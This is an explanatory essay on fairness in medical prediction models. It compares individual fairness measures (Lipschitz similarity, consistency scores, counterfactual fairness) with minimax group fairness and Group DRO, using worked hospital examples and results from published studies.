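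The condition suits estimated risks better than flags. A flag is on or off, so D can only be 0 or 1. With L at 1, any two patients less than 1 apart would need the same flag. If a chain of such small differences linked the healthiest patient to the sickest, the model would have to flag everyone or nobody. Dwork and colleagues avoid this by making the classifier's decisions partly random, so that similar people have similar chances of each outcome. Few hospitals would prescribe statins partly at random, but they can apply the condition to the estimated risks and accept that any threshold can separate patients with nearly equal risks, such as 9.9% and 10.1%.

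Many models can satisfy the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore add a loss function, which gives how bad each possible decision would be for each person, and choose the model with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition. They show that a computer can solve this problem efficiently. They want the similarity measure to be public and open to revision, and expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. An auditor could also use the measure to check an existing model, even if the measure relied on information that the model did not have.

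### Comparing patients with their nearest neighbours

Ten thousand patients make about 50 million pairs. A common shortcut, which Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, compares each patient with a few of the most similar ones. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, give the formula for this consistency score:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |

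Here n is the number of patients, ŷᵢ is the prediction for patient i, and the inner sum covers that patient's k nearest neighbours. A score of 1 means every patient's prediction equals the average of their neighbours' predictions. Suppose a woman has a predicted risk of 18% and her five nearest neighbours have predicted risks of 9%, 10%, 11%, 12% and 13%. Their average is 11%, so she contributes a difference of 0.07. If that were also the average difference across all patients, the model would score 0.93.

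High scores are easy to get when the outcome is rare. A model that flagged 2% of patients at random would score about 0.96, because most patients and most of their neighbours would be unflagged. Differences between neighbours can also cancel out. If a patient has a predicted risk of 18% and two neighbours have risks of 3% and 33%, the patient's risk matches the neighbours' average, although the three predictions are very different. A hospital that reports the score should also report the score that random flagging would get.

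### Counterfactual fairness and its causal model

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, compare a patient with a hypothetical version of the same patient. Write G for the protected attribute, X for the other recorded features and Ŷ for the prediction, and let Ŷ[G←g′] be the prediction if the attribute were set to g′. A model is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ[G←g] = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ[G←g′] = y | X = x, G = g)

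for every prediction y and every other value g′ of the attribute. Both sides concern the same patient, with features x and attribute g.

To calculate the right-hand side, the developer needs a causal model. This has an equation for each recorded variable, showing how it depends on its causes, including background factors that nobody has recorded. Suppose that haemoglobin, in grams per decilitre, is 13.5 + U for women and 15 + U for men, where U stands for everything else that affects the reading. These numbers are only illustrative. For a woman with a reading of 12, the calculation has three steps:

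1. Infer the background factors from her record. Her U is 12 − 13.5, or −1.5.
2. Change her sex to male in the causal model.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on sex. The hypothetical man's reading is 15 − 1.5, or 13.5.

A counterfactually fair model must predict the same risk for the woman with a reading of 12 and the man with a reading of 13.5. A model that uses U, the distance from the norm for the patient's sex, meets this requirement, but one that treats any low reading as a sign of illness regardless of sex does not. Kusner and colleagues prove that any model is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect.

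A well-known example shows why deleting an attribute such as race from a model is not enough. An insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. If the insurer ignores race, these drivers pay too much. If it includes race in a simple linear model, it can separate the two reasons for choosing red and charge these drivers correctly.

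The method depends heavily on its causal equations. Kusner and colleagues call them a strong assumption, and *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which hypothetical worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one. Two experts with different causal models could disagree about whether the same prediction is fair.

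A further difficulty arises when a disease really is more common in one group. If the background factors have the same distribution in both groups, a model that uses only those factors will produce the same distribution of estimates in both. This is demographic parity, and *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes the same connection. Kusner and colleagues accept that if group membership causes the outcome, a fair model should aim at a version of the outcome without that influence. This is reasonable for a loan, where discrimination may have caused the borrower's default, but not for breast cancer, because a model that gave men and women the same estimates would be useless for deciding whom to screen. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that allow some effects of the attribute and block others, but then the developer must decide which routes from sex or race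 to disease are acceptable.

### Changing only the protected attribute

Many researchers use a simpler test, in which they change a patient's recorded sex or race, leave every other input alone and see whether the prediction changes. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define the counterfactual patient this way. Liu and colleagues (2023) object that such a change can create a "phantom" who is unlikely to exist, because men and women differ biologically. In the haemoglobin example, the test would compare a woman and a man who both have a reading of 12. The man's reading is further below normal for his sex, so a good model might rightly give him a higher risk.

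Kusner and colleagues have a good reply, because their definition changes everything that sex affects as well as sex itself. The hypothetical man in their calculation has a reading of 13.5, which is as far below the male norm as hers is below the female one. The objection therefore applies to the shortcut but not to the definition. But the reply works only if the causal equations are right, and for most diseases nobody has a complete set.

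The emergency department study, *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, shows how little the shortcut can reveal. Its researchers used 173,856 visits to predict which patients would wait at least 30 minutes. They were most concerned about the false-negative rate, the share of long waits that the model missed, which was 21% overall. They then changed one attribute at a time and kept the other inputs fixed:

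| Change to the record | False-negative rate by original group | False-negative rate after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Female to male | Women 18%, men 24% | 21% |
| Black to White | Black patients 24%, White patients 24% | 21% |
| Hispanic to White | Hispanic patients 15%, White patients 24% | 21% |
| Uninsured to insured | Uninsured patients 17%, insured patients 23% | 21% |

According to the study's text, the changes improved the false-negative rates, but its table gives the same 21% as before in every case. A plausible explanation is that the attributes had little direct effect on the average prediction, and that the gaps between groups came from differences in how common long waits were and from inputs that stayed fixed. Language was one such input, so a Spanish-speaking Hispanic patient became a Spanish-speaking, non-Hispanic White patient.

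An unchanged average doesn't establish counterfactual fairness either, which is defined for each patient. If changing patients' sex turned 100 correct flags into misses and 100 misses into correct flags, 200 people would get different predictions but the false-negative rate would stay the same. The researchers would have learned more by reporting how many individual predictions changed, and by how much.

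According to Liu and colleagues (2023), the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which the American transplant network uses to judge donated kidneys, predicts a higher risk of graft failure for Black donors than for other donors with otherwise identical details. As a result, fewer kidneys from Black donors are eligible. Critics called this unfair, but later research suggested that genetic factors might justify some difference. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing race with those genetic factors so that the index can distinguish between Black donors who have the relevant genes and those who don't, which a single adjustment for race cannot do.

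### Two patients with the same risk and different treatment

Suppose a developer equalises sensitivity by setting a decision threshold of 20% for group A and 16% for group B. Two patients, one from each group, both have an estimated risk of 18%, and we assume for now that both estimates are precise. The model flags the patient from group B but not the one from group A.

If equal risk makes the two patients alike, d is 0, and the similarity condition allows no difference between their decisions, whatever the value of L. The decisions do differ, so the condition is violated. A single threshold would treat the patients alike but bring back the gap in sensitivity. Benítez-Peña and colleagues illustrate the same conflict for demographic parity, where separate thresholds give neighbouring people from different groups different decisions. They also explain why the conflict is hard to avoid when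 a developer corrects a finished model. If the model's predictions depend on group, the correction has to take group into account, so two people with the same original prediction can end up with different ones.

Binns replies that the conflict depends on what similarity means. In his example, if a college admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers one group's entrance test scores by an average of 100 points, it can treat an applicant from that group who scored 1,500 as similar to one from the other group who scored 1,600. An individual measure then makes the same allowance for disadvantage as a group measure would.

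This can happen in medicine too. Suppose the records understate illness in group B, as health-care costs understated the needs of Black patients, so that an estimate of 16% in group B corresponds to a true risk of 20%. The patient from group B with an estimate of 18% would then be sicker than the patient from group A with the same estimate. The separate thresholds would start flagging patients in both groups at the same true risk, so they would satisfy individual fairness and close the gap.

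But if the estimates are well calibrated in both groups, 18% means the same risk for both patients, and the sensitivity gap exists because more of group B's cases occur among people with fairly low estimated risks. Separate thresholds would then treat people at equal risk differently to narrow that gap. Binns is right that people often blame the choice of measure for a disagreement about the facts, but here the hospital would still have to choose between shared and separate thresholds with the facts settled. It should check calibration within each group before changing any thresholds, using an outcome that does not share the suspected bias.

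Dwork and colleagues work out exactly when individual fairness guarantees demographic parity. This depends on the earthmover distance between the groups, the smallest average distance that members of one group would have to move for it to match the other. Suppose that patients are either mildly or severely ill, that the distance between the two types is 0.6, and that 10% of group A and 20% of group B are severely ill. Matching the groups would require moving 10% of group A by 0.6, so the earthmover distance is 0.06. With L at 1, the shares of patients that an individually fair model flags in the two groups can differ by at most six percentage points. If both groups contain the same mix of patients, the distance is 0 and demographic parity follows.

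Imposing both demographic parity and individual fairness can make a model useless when the groups are very different. Dwork and colleagues imagine a small group whose members nearly all belong to a low category, while most of the majority belongs to a high one. Demographic parity requires the small group to get much the same treatment as the majority. Individual fairness then requires majority members in the low category to get the same treatment as the small group, so everyone ends up treated alike. They propose keeping parity between the groups and the similarity condition within each group, but relaxing that condition for pairs from different groups. The two patients at 18% would be one of those pairs.

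### Individual fairness in health-care research

Anderson and Visweswaran wrote the first review devoted to individual fairness that they could find. They searched PubMed, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and medRxiv for work from January 2013 to November 2024. The databases returned 2,498 articles, and the reviewers found seven more through citations. They included 32, of which 22 concerned consistency between similar people and 10 judged similarity through counterfactuals. Only six discussed health care:

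- Rahman and Purushotham developed an individually fair method for survival analysis, which estimates the time until an event such as death. They aimed to reduce unfairness from incomplete follow-up in clinical trials.
- Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people about what fairness means in predictive systems. Many doubted the individual approach, and one said, "I think it's tricky to compare things this way". More of them favoured group measures, but they disagreed about which ones.
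- Chien and colleagues argued that individual or counterfactual fairness is more useful than group fairness for clinical trials, although group methods are simpler.
- Tal argued that doctors often want to know what would happen to a patient under a different treatment, while most models predict what happened to similar patients under the treatment they received.
- Jun and colleagues used health records to study how social conditions affect deaths within 30 days of infection with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium.
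- Zhou and colleagues trained a model that estimates the age of a fetal brain from scans to be more consistent between common and rare ages.

The list is weaker than its length suggests. The interviews by Cheng and colleagues were about predicting child maltreatment, which is at best loosely clinical. Tal makes a conceptual argument. Jun and colleagues did not present their work as counterfactual fairness, yet Anderson and Visweswaran describe it as a rare example of an individual method applied to real health records.

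The search probably also missed relevant work because it relied on the phrase "individual fairness" or similar terms. Liu and colleagues' larger review of 467 clinical studies found 20 that used individual measures, and Matos and colleagues catalogued only two such measures. Even the most generous count is a few dozen attempts, and none of these reviews identifies an individual measure in routine clinical use.

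### Learning which patients are similar

The main practical obstacle is the similarity measure, and Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that justifying one is among the hardest parts of their approach. They suggest starting with existing tools such as AALIM, a cardiology research project that used heart scans, heart sounds, electrical tracings and doctors' reports to find earlier patients similar to the current one. AALIM showed that medical software could make such comparisons, though it did not provide a finished similarity measure. Dwork and colleagues also suggest asking a panel of experts about selected pairs of patients and using their answers to work out how similar other pairs are.

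Olson and colleagues develop this last idea. Their method needs a list of features for each patient and experts' answers to questions such as "Is patient i more similar to patient j or to patient k?" People often find this easier than giving a distance as a number. The method assumes that the experts have a common measure in mind, of the form

d²(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ K (x − x′)

where K is a table of weights. If K gives weight only to age and blood pressure, two patients who differ only in height are at distance 0. The method also allows for mistakes by assuming that the answers follow a Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

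P(the expert chooses k) = exp(d²(i, j)) / [exp(d²(i, j)) + exp(d²(i, k))]

If the squared distance is 2 to patient j and 1 to patient k, the expert will choose k 73% of the time. If the distances are equal, the expert is equally likely to choose either patient. The algorithm roughly estimates K from all the answers, then adjusts the estimate step by step to make those answers more probable. Olson and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the estimate approaches the true weights as the numbers of patients and steps grow.

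The method was tested on synthetic data and on real data about employment, credit and other subjects, including an American health survey with diabetes as the outcome. Models were then trained to be fair under the learned measure and checked under the true one. The main test uses the ratio between a model's error on a person and its error on a similar person for whom it performs worse, so a value close to 1 is good. For diabetes, the ratio was 1.0009 under the learned measure and 0.9995 under the true one. The two measures agreed less closely on the worst-treated pairs. In the credit-card data, the largest difference in predictions relative to distance was 2.47 under the learned measure and 0.95 under the true one.

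The researchers simulated every answer from a random "true" measure they generated for each dataset, rather than asking clinicians. In the tests with 120 invented people, the algorithm received roughly 840,000 answers, covering about half of all possible questions. At ten seconds each, these would take one clinician more than 2,300 hours. A hospital might need far fewer, because the experiments were not designed to find the smallest workable number. They show that the algorithm can recover a shared measure of similarity if one exists, but whether cardiologists or oncologists share one is unknown.

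Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, propose a method for identifying the particular patients whom a model treats inconsistently. For each patient, the method uses patient descriptions to find others within a chosen distance, then averages the model's predictions for them, giving closer patients more weight. The patient's score is the gap between their own prediction and that average. A developer can also add the average squared gap to the model's training objective, with a weight that sets how much consistency matters relative to accuracy.

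If every pair of neighbours satisfies the similarity condition, no patient's score can exceed L times the chosen distance. A score within that limit doesn't guarantee that every pair satisfies the condition, because differences between neighbours can cancel out, as they can in the older consistency score. Zhao and Ng therefore also measured pairwise differences directly, and found that these too became smaller with stronger training for consistency.

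The data included two clinical datasets with death as the outcome, one of 7,874 people and one of 481. Giving consistency more weight generally reduced the number of people with large gaps. Accuracy fell by varying amounts, and the survival results depended on the dataset, particularly for the smaller clinical one. The researchers calculated similarity from the recorded features and did not ask doctors whether the resulting neighbours were medically comparable.

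A hospital would need to watch two features of the score. First, a patient's score can change when the comparison group changes, even if their prediction stays the same. Second, a patient with no neighbours gets a perfect score of 0, because the method compares them only with themselves. Someone with a rare combination of illnesses could therefore appear to be treated fairly because nobody resembles them. Zhao and Ng recommend reporting how many patients have neighbours, and a hospital should also list those who don't.

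### Objections to relying on similarity

A model can satisfy individual fairness by treating everyone equally badly. Anderson and Visweswaran attribute this objection to Fleisher, whose example is an algorithm that gives every person a negative decision. The objection also applies to the most common group measures, although Anderson and Visweswaran say that such an algorithm would fail group fairness. A model that flags nobody has a sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. Dwork and colleagues anticipated the objection, and their loss function addresses it by selecting the most useful of the models that satisfy individual fairness. An auditor who checks similarity but not accuracy would not catch a model that treats everyone equally badly.

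Disagreement about clinical similarity is a more serious problem. Two patients may be alike for a decision about statins and very different for a decision about surgery, so each task needs its own similarity measure. Specialists may disagree even about a single task. Dwork and colleagues reply that the measure need only be society's best current approximation, and that publishing it would let people challenge it. Group measures also involve contested choices about which groups to compare and which error matters most. But a hospital can calculate sensitivity in two groups before anyone settles those choices, whereas it can't check individual fairness until someone decides which patients are alike.

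One way to reduce the disagreement is to define two patients as similar if they have the same true probability of the outcome. Binns describes a related approach, in which a model is fair if its estimate for each person equals that person's true probability. The definition is clear, but nobody observes the true probability. The model would automatically pass if the hospital used the model's own estimates instead, so the hospital would need a separate and better source of information about each patient's risk.

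The strongest objection is that a similarity measure built from biased records will repeat their bias. If the measure relied on health-care costs, as the American model of health needs did, a Black patient and a White patient with the same costs would count as similar. A model that gave them the same score would satisfy individual fairness, although the Black patient would probably be sicker. A measure learned from doctors' comparisons could have the same fault if the doctors saw only the biased records.

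Binns, like Dwork and colleagues, would respond by adjusting the similarity measure to allow for the disadvantage. This is sound in principle, but a developer can't tell from one patient's record how large the adjustment should be. Working that out requires a comparison between groups, like the one that exposed the problem with the cost-based model.

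## The case for minimax fairness: improving results for the worst-served group

Comparing groups can reveal which one a model serves badly, but parity measures only require the gap to close. They don't require the badly served group to end up better off. Minimax fairness makes that group's results the target. It chooses the model f whose worst group error is smallest, which means solving

min over f of max over g of R_g(f)

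where R_g(f), the group risk, is the model's average error among the patients in group g. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, write the group risk as

R_g(f) = (1/n_g) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum covers the n_g patients in the group, and the loss L measures how wrong the prediction f(xᵢ) is, given the outcome yᵢ.

In the hospital example, let the loss be 1 for a missed case or a false positive and 0 otherwise. The model then makes 990 errors among the 9,000 patients in group A (11%) and 180 among the 1,000 in group B (18%). Suppose a second model has error rates of 12% for group A and 15% for group B. The second model is better by the minimax measure because the worst group error rate falls from 18% to 15%, even though total errors rise from 1,170 to 1,230.

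R_g is an average over a group, so minimax fairness is a group measure and needs the same data as equalised odds. Its goal is to prioritise the worst-off group rather than to make groups equal. The averaging can also limit the choice of training loss. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025), a study of software that outlines the heart on MRI scans, had to drop part of its usual loss for minimax training because that part was calculated from totals over a whole batch of scans and did not break down into an average.

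### Equality that helps nobody

A developer could equalise the first model's error rates by making it wrong about another 630 patients in group A. Both groups would then have an error rate of 18%, and nobody in group B would be better off. Reaching equality by making results worse for better-served groups, without helping the others, is called levelling down.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain how levelling down arises unintentionally. A parity measure requires two figures to match but does not set their level. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the measure, and the way to satisfy it with the least loss of accuracy is to change the model's least confident predictions in both groups. To equalise sensitivity in the hospital example, a method might flag 10 more of group B's sick patients and stop flagging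 45 of group A's, so that both groups end up at 75%. Raising group B to 80% instead would mean flagging patients with a lower predicted risk, which usually produces more false positives.

When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data, the code achieved parity partly by making results worse for the better-served group. Developers can easily miss this if they report only the gap between groups.

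Levelling down is particularly hard to defend in cancer screening, because finding one patient's cancer doesn't require missing another's. Mittelstadt and colleagues say levelling down may be justified when it removes an unfair advantage in access to something scarce, or as a temporary protest, as when an Oregon county suspended all marriage licences during a dispute over same-sex marriage. A developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the majority until the company improved it for everyone, but not while doctors were relying on the model to find disease.

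The argument for minimax fairness changes when care is scarce. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) suggests minimax fairness for diagnosis but parity for allocating intensive-care beds, which fits the earlier case for equal sensitivity when patients compete for care.

### No unnecessary harm

Minimax fairness depends only on the error rate in the worst-served group, so a model with error rates of 12% in group A and 15% in group B ties with one that has rates of 14% and 15%. The second model makes 180 more mistakes in group A and the same number in group B. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) exclude such models by requiring Pareto optimality, a condition they call "no unnecessary harm". A model is Pareto-optimal if no other available model does at least as well in every group and better in at least one. Diana and colleagues break ties by choosing the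 model with the lowest overall error.

A minimax model also leaves no group worse off than a model with equal errors would. If a model has the same error, e, in every group, the minimax model's highest group error can't exceed e, so no group has an error above e. If a policy requires equal errors, a developer can therefore start from the minimax model and deliberately worsen the results of the better-served groups, which shows how much the requirement harms them.

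With two groups, the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap in error between groups is also the minimax model. With three groups, they can be different models. Suppose one model has errors of 10%, 18% and 20%, and another has errors of 14%, 15% and 21%. The second has a smaller gap (7 points versus 10) but a higher worst-group error (21% versus 20%).

### Reweighting the groups

Diana and colleagues describe training as a game between a learner, who fits models, and a regulator, who decides how much each group counts. In the hospital example it would go as follows:

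1. Give each group a weight λ_g equal to its share of the patients: 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B.
2. Train the model that minimises the weighted error, Σ λ_g R_g(f). In the first round, this is the ordinary model.
3. Measure the error in each group, here 11% and 18%.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(ηR_g), where η controls the size of the step. With η at 1, group B's share of the total weight rises from 10% to about 10.6%.
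5. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat until the worst group error stops falling.

As long as group B has the higher error, its share of the weight keeps growing and the model fits group B's patients more closely, though it usually fits group A's somewhat less closely. If group A's error becomes higher, group A's weight starts to grow faster. The protected attribute is needed only during training, so a doctor doesn't have to enter a patient's race to get a prediction.

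The result is the whole collection of trained models, with one drawn at random for each prediction. Few doctors would accept this random choice, but when the loss is a function such as squared error, a developer can instead average the models' risk estimates without increasing any group's loss.

Diana and colleagues prove that, with K groups, the worst group error is within ε of the best possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. For two groups and an ε of one percentage point, that means training about 3,500 models. The proof assumes that step 2 always finds the best model for the current weights. This assumption is realistic for linear regression, but not for minimising classification errors, where the researchers had to use approximate methods.

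Martinez and colleagues use a variant that records the lowest worst-group error so far and moves weight towards every group whose current error is at or above it. For neural networks, the usual choice is group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of patients. Its stated aim is to do well on the worst mixture of groups the model might be used on. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains why this is equivalent to minimising the worst group's error. Any mixture of groups A and B has an error between 11% and 18%, so the worst mixture consists entirely of group B.

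### Why minimax fairness sometimes gets called individual

One likely reason for the appeal of minimax fairness is its link with John Rawls, whose max-min principle judges an arrangement by how the worst off fare under it. In the standard minimax formula, the worst off are a group, though the term could suggest an individual.

Another advantage of minimax fairness is that some versions need no group labels and work from individual patients' errors. Hashimoto and colleagues used distributionally robust optimisation in 2018 to protect every sufficiently large group without knowing who belonged to it. Of all the possible groups containing 10% of patients, for example, the worst served is the 10% with the largest losses. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) describes two later methods that change the weights of individual patients. In adversarially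 reweighted learning, by Lahoti and colleagues, a second model sets the weights to make the first model's weighted loss as large as possible. Just Train Twice trains a model normally, then trains another with extra weight on the patients the first one got wrong.

These methods could help a hospital that doesn't record race, but they don't test whether similar patients get similar predictions. They can also concentrate on the wrong people. A low-risk patient who dies will have a large loss even under the best possible model, so the patients with the largest losses may have little in common except an unlikely outcome.

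### Intensive-care notes and skin lesions

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2019), in *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, tested an early version of their method on notes from a Boston intensive-care unit. A neural network used the frequency of each of 10,000 common words in the notes to predict which patients would die. The researchers defined eight groups by age (under or over 55), race (White or non-White) and whether the patient died. They chose the Pareto-optimal model with the smallest gap between groups. With eight groups, this is not necessarily the minimax model. The table compares it with ordinary training and with balanced training, which samples every group equally. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy in each group.

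| Training method | Overall accuracy | Lowest group accuracy | Deaths predicted per 1,000 patients | False alarms per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.5% | 21.4% | 27 | 17 |
| Balanced | 78.9% | 66.9% | 78 | 175 |
| Smallest gap, no unnecessary harm | 75.7% | 71.4% | 84 | 213 |

The large improvement in the worst group is weak evidence about differences by race or age, because the groups were also defined by outcome. Accuracy in the groups that died is therefore the model's sensitivity. About 114 of every 1,000 patients died, and the ordinary model missed most of these deaths in every age and racial group. Lowering its decision threshold would also have found more deaths and raised more false alarms. Most of the gain came from balancing, and the new method found only about six more deaths per 1,000 patients, with 38 more false alarms.

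The 2020 paper repeated the test with the minimax definition. The worst group's accuracy was 19.0% with ordinary training, 66.8% with balancing and 72.6% with minimax training. Overall accuracy fell from 89.5% with ordinary training to 79.4% with balancing and 76.2% with minimax training. Minimax training did improve on balancing for the worst group, but the groups were still defined partly by the outcome.

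In the skin lesion test, the researchers treated each diagnosis as a group because ordinary training showed no significant discrimination by age or race. They used more than 10,000 images of seven kinds of lesion. In the 2019 version, accuracy on melanoma rose from 32.7% with ordinary training to 48.1% with balancing and 53.8% with the new method. Accuracy on harmless moles, which made up 81% of the images, fell from 96.0% to 90.9% and 83.5%. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, balancing raised accuracy from 56.7% to 76.7%, but the new method returned it to 56.7%. Whether the new method's gain over balancing on melanoma justifies this loss depends on the harm of missing each cancer, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

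### Larger comparisons with ordinary training

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a much more relevant test in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. They used an updated version of the Stanford records from the earlier study of parity penalties, covering 212,140 patients, and two intensive-care databases with 21,139 and 30,680 patients. The models predicted death in hospital in all three datasets, and also predicted long stays and readmission at Stanford. The researchers defined groups by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of Group DRO.

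With few exceptions, ordinary training did best overall and for each group, including the worst-served one. In the Stanford death model, Group DRO slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 to 90, reducing the average error in estimated risk by 0.0037. But when the groups were age bands, it also tended to reduce the AUROC and worsen calibration, especially for younger patients. Balanced sampling improved calibration for Black patients by a similar amount, 0.0035. These exceptions make the alternatives worth trying, but the study found no pattern that developers could use to predict a benefit.

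Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result with chest X-rays from two large American collections. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any abnormality, and compared ordinary training with nine alternatives. No method, including Group DRO, significantly beat balanced sampling for the worst group. The two methods without group labels, adversarial reweighting and Just Train Twice, seemed to do worse and gave less well-calibrated estimates.

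The same study tested three penalties for departures from equalised odds. Heavy penalties closed the gaps in sensitivity and false-positive rates between ethnic groups, but only by making the model worse for every group. Together with the earlier results on patient records, this is strong evidence against using penalties to train for equalised odds. Minimax training also failed to beat a simpler method, so these results are not evidence that it works.

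In MEDFAIR, the broadest of these tests, Zong and colleagues used eleven training methods to train more than 7,000 models on ten collections of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. None of the specialised methods was significantly better than ordinary training, whether the test patients came from the same source as the training data or from a different one.

Changing how developers choose among models they have already trained did help in one study. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the best overall result. Zong and colleagues also tried keeping the Pareto-optimal version with the best worst-group AUROC. This significantly improved results for the worst-served group without a significant loss in overall AUROC. Pfohl and colleagues tried a similar rule in the Stanford death model, but worst-group AUROC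 did not improve and calibration became worse. Still, the rule takes almost no extra work, so it is worth trying if the developer also checks calibration.

### Why flexible models may gain little

Reweighting can improve a model's results for one group only if the model has been trading them off against results for another. A model with few parameters often does this because it has to fit one rule to everyone. A large neural network can learn different rules for different patients, so it may already perform as well in each group as the data allow.

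Martinez and colleagues analyze mathematically the case where data are unlimited and the model can be as flexible as needed. They show that one model can then achieve the lowest possible error in every group at once if the inputs reveal which group a patient belongs to, or if knowing the group adds no information about the outcome beyond the inputs. In either case, changing the weights has no effect. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that chest X-rays reveal a patient's race, so the first condition may come close to holding in their data.

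A flexible network can also fit its training data almost perfectly. The training error is then near zero in every group, so the algorithm has no worst group to favour, even though error on new patients may differ widely between groups. Developers therefore need to measure each group's error on patients not used in training.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested flexible models on large datasets, and that minimax training might help more with simpler models, smaller datasets or very unequal groups. If it doesn't, they recommend collecting more data from the badly served group or recording better information about its patients. Both take longer than changing an algorithm, but they can reduce errors that no choice of weights will remove.

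### Results from 2025 and 2026

The main negative results date from 2021 and 2022, and some newer studies are more positive. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) used Group DRO to diagnose lung disease from CT scans, with eight groups formed from sex and diagnosis. Compared with focal loss, a method that concentrates on difficult cases, Group DRO raised the average F1 score from 0.795 to 0.809 for men and from 0.758 to 0.822 for women, so the gain for women did not involve levelling down. For squamous-cell cancer in women, the smallest group, the score rose from 0.462 to 0.636.

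*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found steady gains from using Group DRO to correct models that had learned misleading cues, but two rival methods usually did better. Most of its training sets contained only 800 images. The CT study also had little data, with 125 scans in a group described as much larger than the smallest. Pfohl and colleagues thought a benefit more likely under these conditions, so the new results may add to the earlier ones without contradicting them.

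*FAST-CAD* (2025), a study of stroke diagnosis, reports that the gap between groups fell from 12.8% to 2.3% over 500 rounds of Group DRO training. These figures come from the start and end of a single training run, and ordinary training might also have narrowed the gap, so they don't show what Group DRO contributed. None of these three studies is a large comparison on patient records or repeats the earlier benchmarks, so the finding that minimax training rarely beats simple methods on large datasets still stands.

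### Which group counts as the worst

Zhang and colleagues point out that minimax fairness avoids the incompatibility theorems for parity measures because it never requires two groups to match. But the developer still has to choose which error to minimise, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

A model that flags everyone misses nobody, so it has perfect worst-group sensitivity but is useless. This makes missed cases inadequate as the only measure to minimise, even for a dangerous disease, where they seem the natural choice. The false-positive rate has the opposite problem, since a model can reduce it to zero by flagging nobody. Diana and colleagues therefore limit one of these rates in every group while minimising overall error.

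A less obvious problem with average loss is that it tends to be higher where the outcome is more common. If a model gave every patient their group's average risk, its mean squared error would be 0.09 in group A, where prevalence is 10%, and 0.16 in group B, where it is 20%. Group B would count as worse served even though the model did not distinguish between patients within either group. In the Stanford death model, the groups' losses mostly followed their death rates, but the AUROC was 0.73 both for patients aged 18 to 29, of whom 0.7% died, and for those aged 75 to 89, of whom 4.1% died. Pfohl and colleagues tried subtracting the part of the loss due to prevalence, but this did not make Group DRO reliably better than ordinary training.

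The choice of groups matters just as much. In the earlier gerrymandering example, a minimax method applied to race and sex separately would show 25% of cases missed in every group, which hides the 40% missed among White men and Black women. The algorithm by Diana and colleagues allows overlapping groups, so a developer can add combinations of race and sex, but these groups are smaller, so their error is harder to measure.

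Another objection concerns a group whose outcomes are inherently hard to predict. Its error stays high, so its weight in training keeps growing, which may greatly increase errors in other groups while barely helping this one. Suppose group A has 9,000 patients and group B has 1,000. One model has errors of 12% in group A and 15% in group B, and another has errors of 14% and 14.9%. The second is better under minimax fairness because its highest group error is lower, but it makes 180 more mistakes in group A and only one fewer in group B. Both models can be Pareto-optimal, so the condition of no unnecessary harm doesn't rule out the second. Developers can limit how far the weights move, as the CT study did with a penalty, or accept a slightly higher worst-group error when this gives much better results overall.

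The high error may also come from bad labels. In one of the X-ray collections, software labelled some of the radiologists' reports as showing no abnormality. A radiologist checked 1,200 of these labels and agreed with only 64.1%. Agreement was lowest for patients aged 80 and over, for whom the models also performed worst. Giving these patients more weight could train a model to reproduce the labelling mistakes more closely. Developers should find out why the worst-served group has a high error before reweighting.

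### A minimum for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, which they call a minimum rate constraint. If a hospital required a sensitivity of at least 75%, group A would already pass with 80%, and the model would need to find 10 more of group B's sick patients. Missing more patients in group A would not help the hospital meet the requirement. Once group B reached 75%, the hospital would not have to keep pursuing tiny improvements at everyone else's expense.

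Diana and colleagues solve a relaxed version of the minimax problem for total error, minimising overall error while keeping every group's error below a ceiling, γ. Pure minimax fairness sets the ceiling as low as any model can reach, but a hospital could set it according to how much harm is acceptable.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested the idea on income data by requiring a minimum share of positive decisions in each group. As they raised the minimum, the lower group's share rose until it matched the higher group's, and then both rose together. Neither group's share fell, but overall accuracy was typically lower than under an ordinary parity constraint with the same gap between groups. In medicine, much of the lost accuracy would come from false positives, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that health services would need more money and staff to follow them up.

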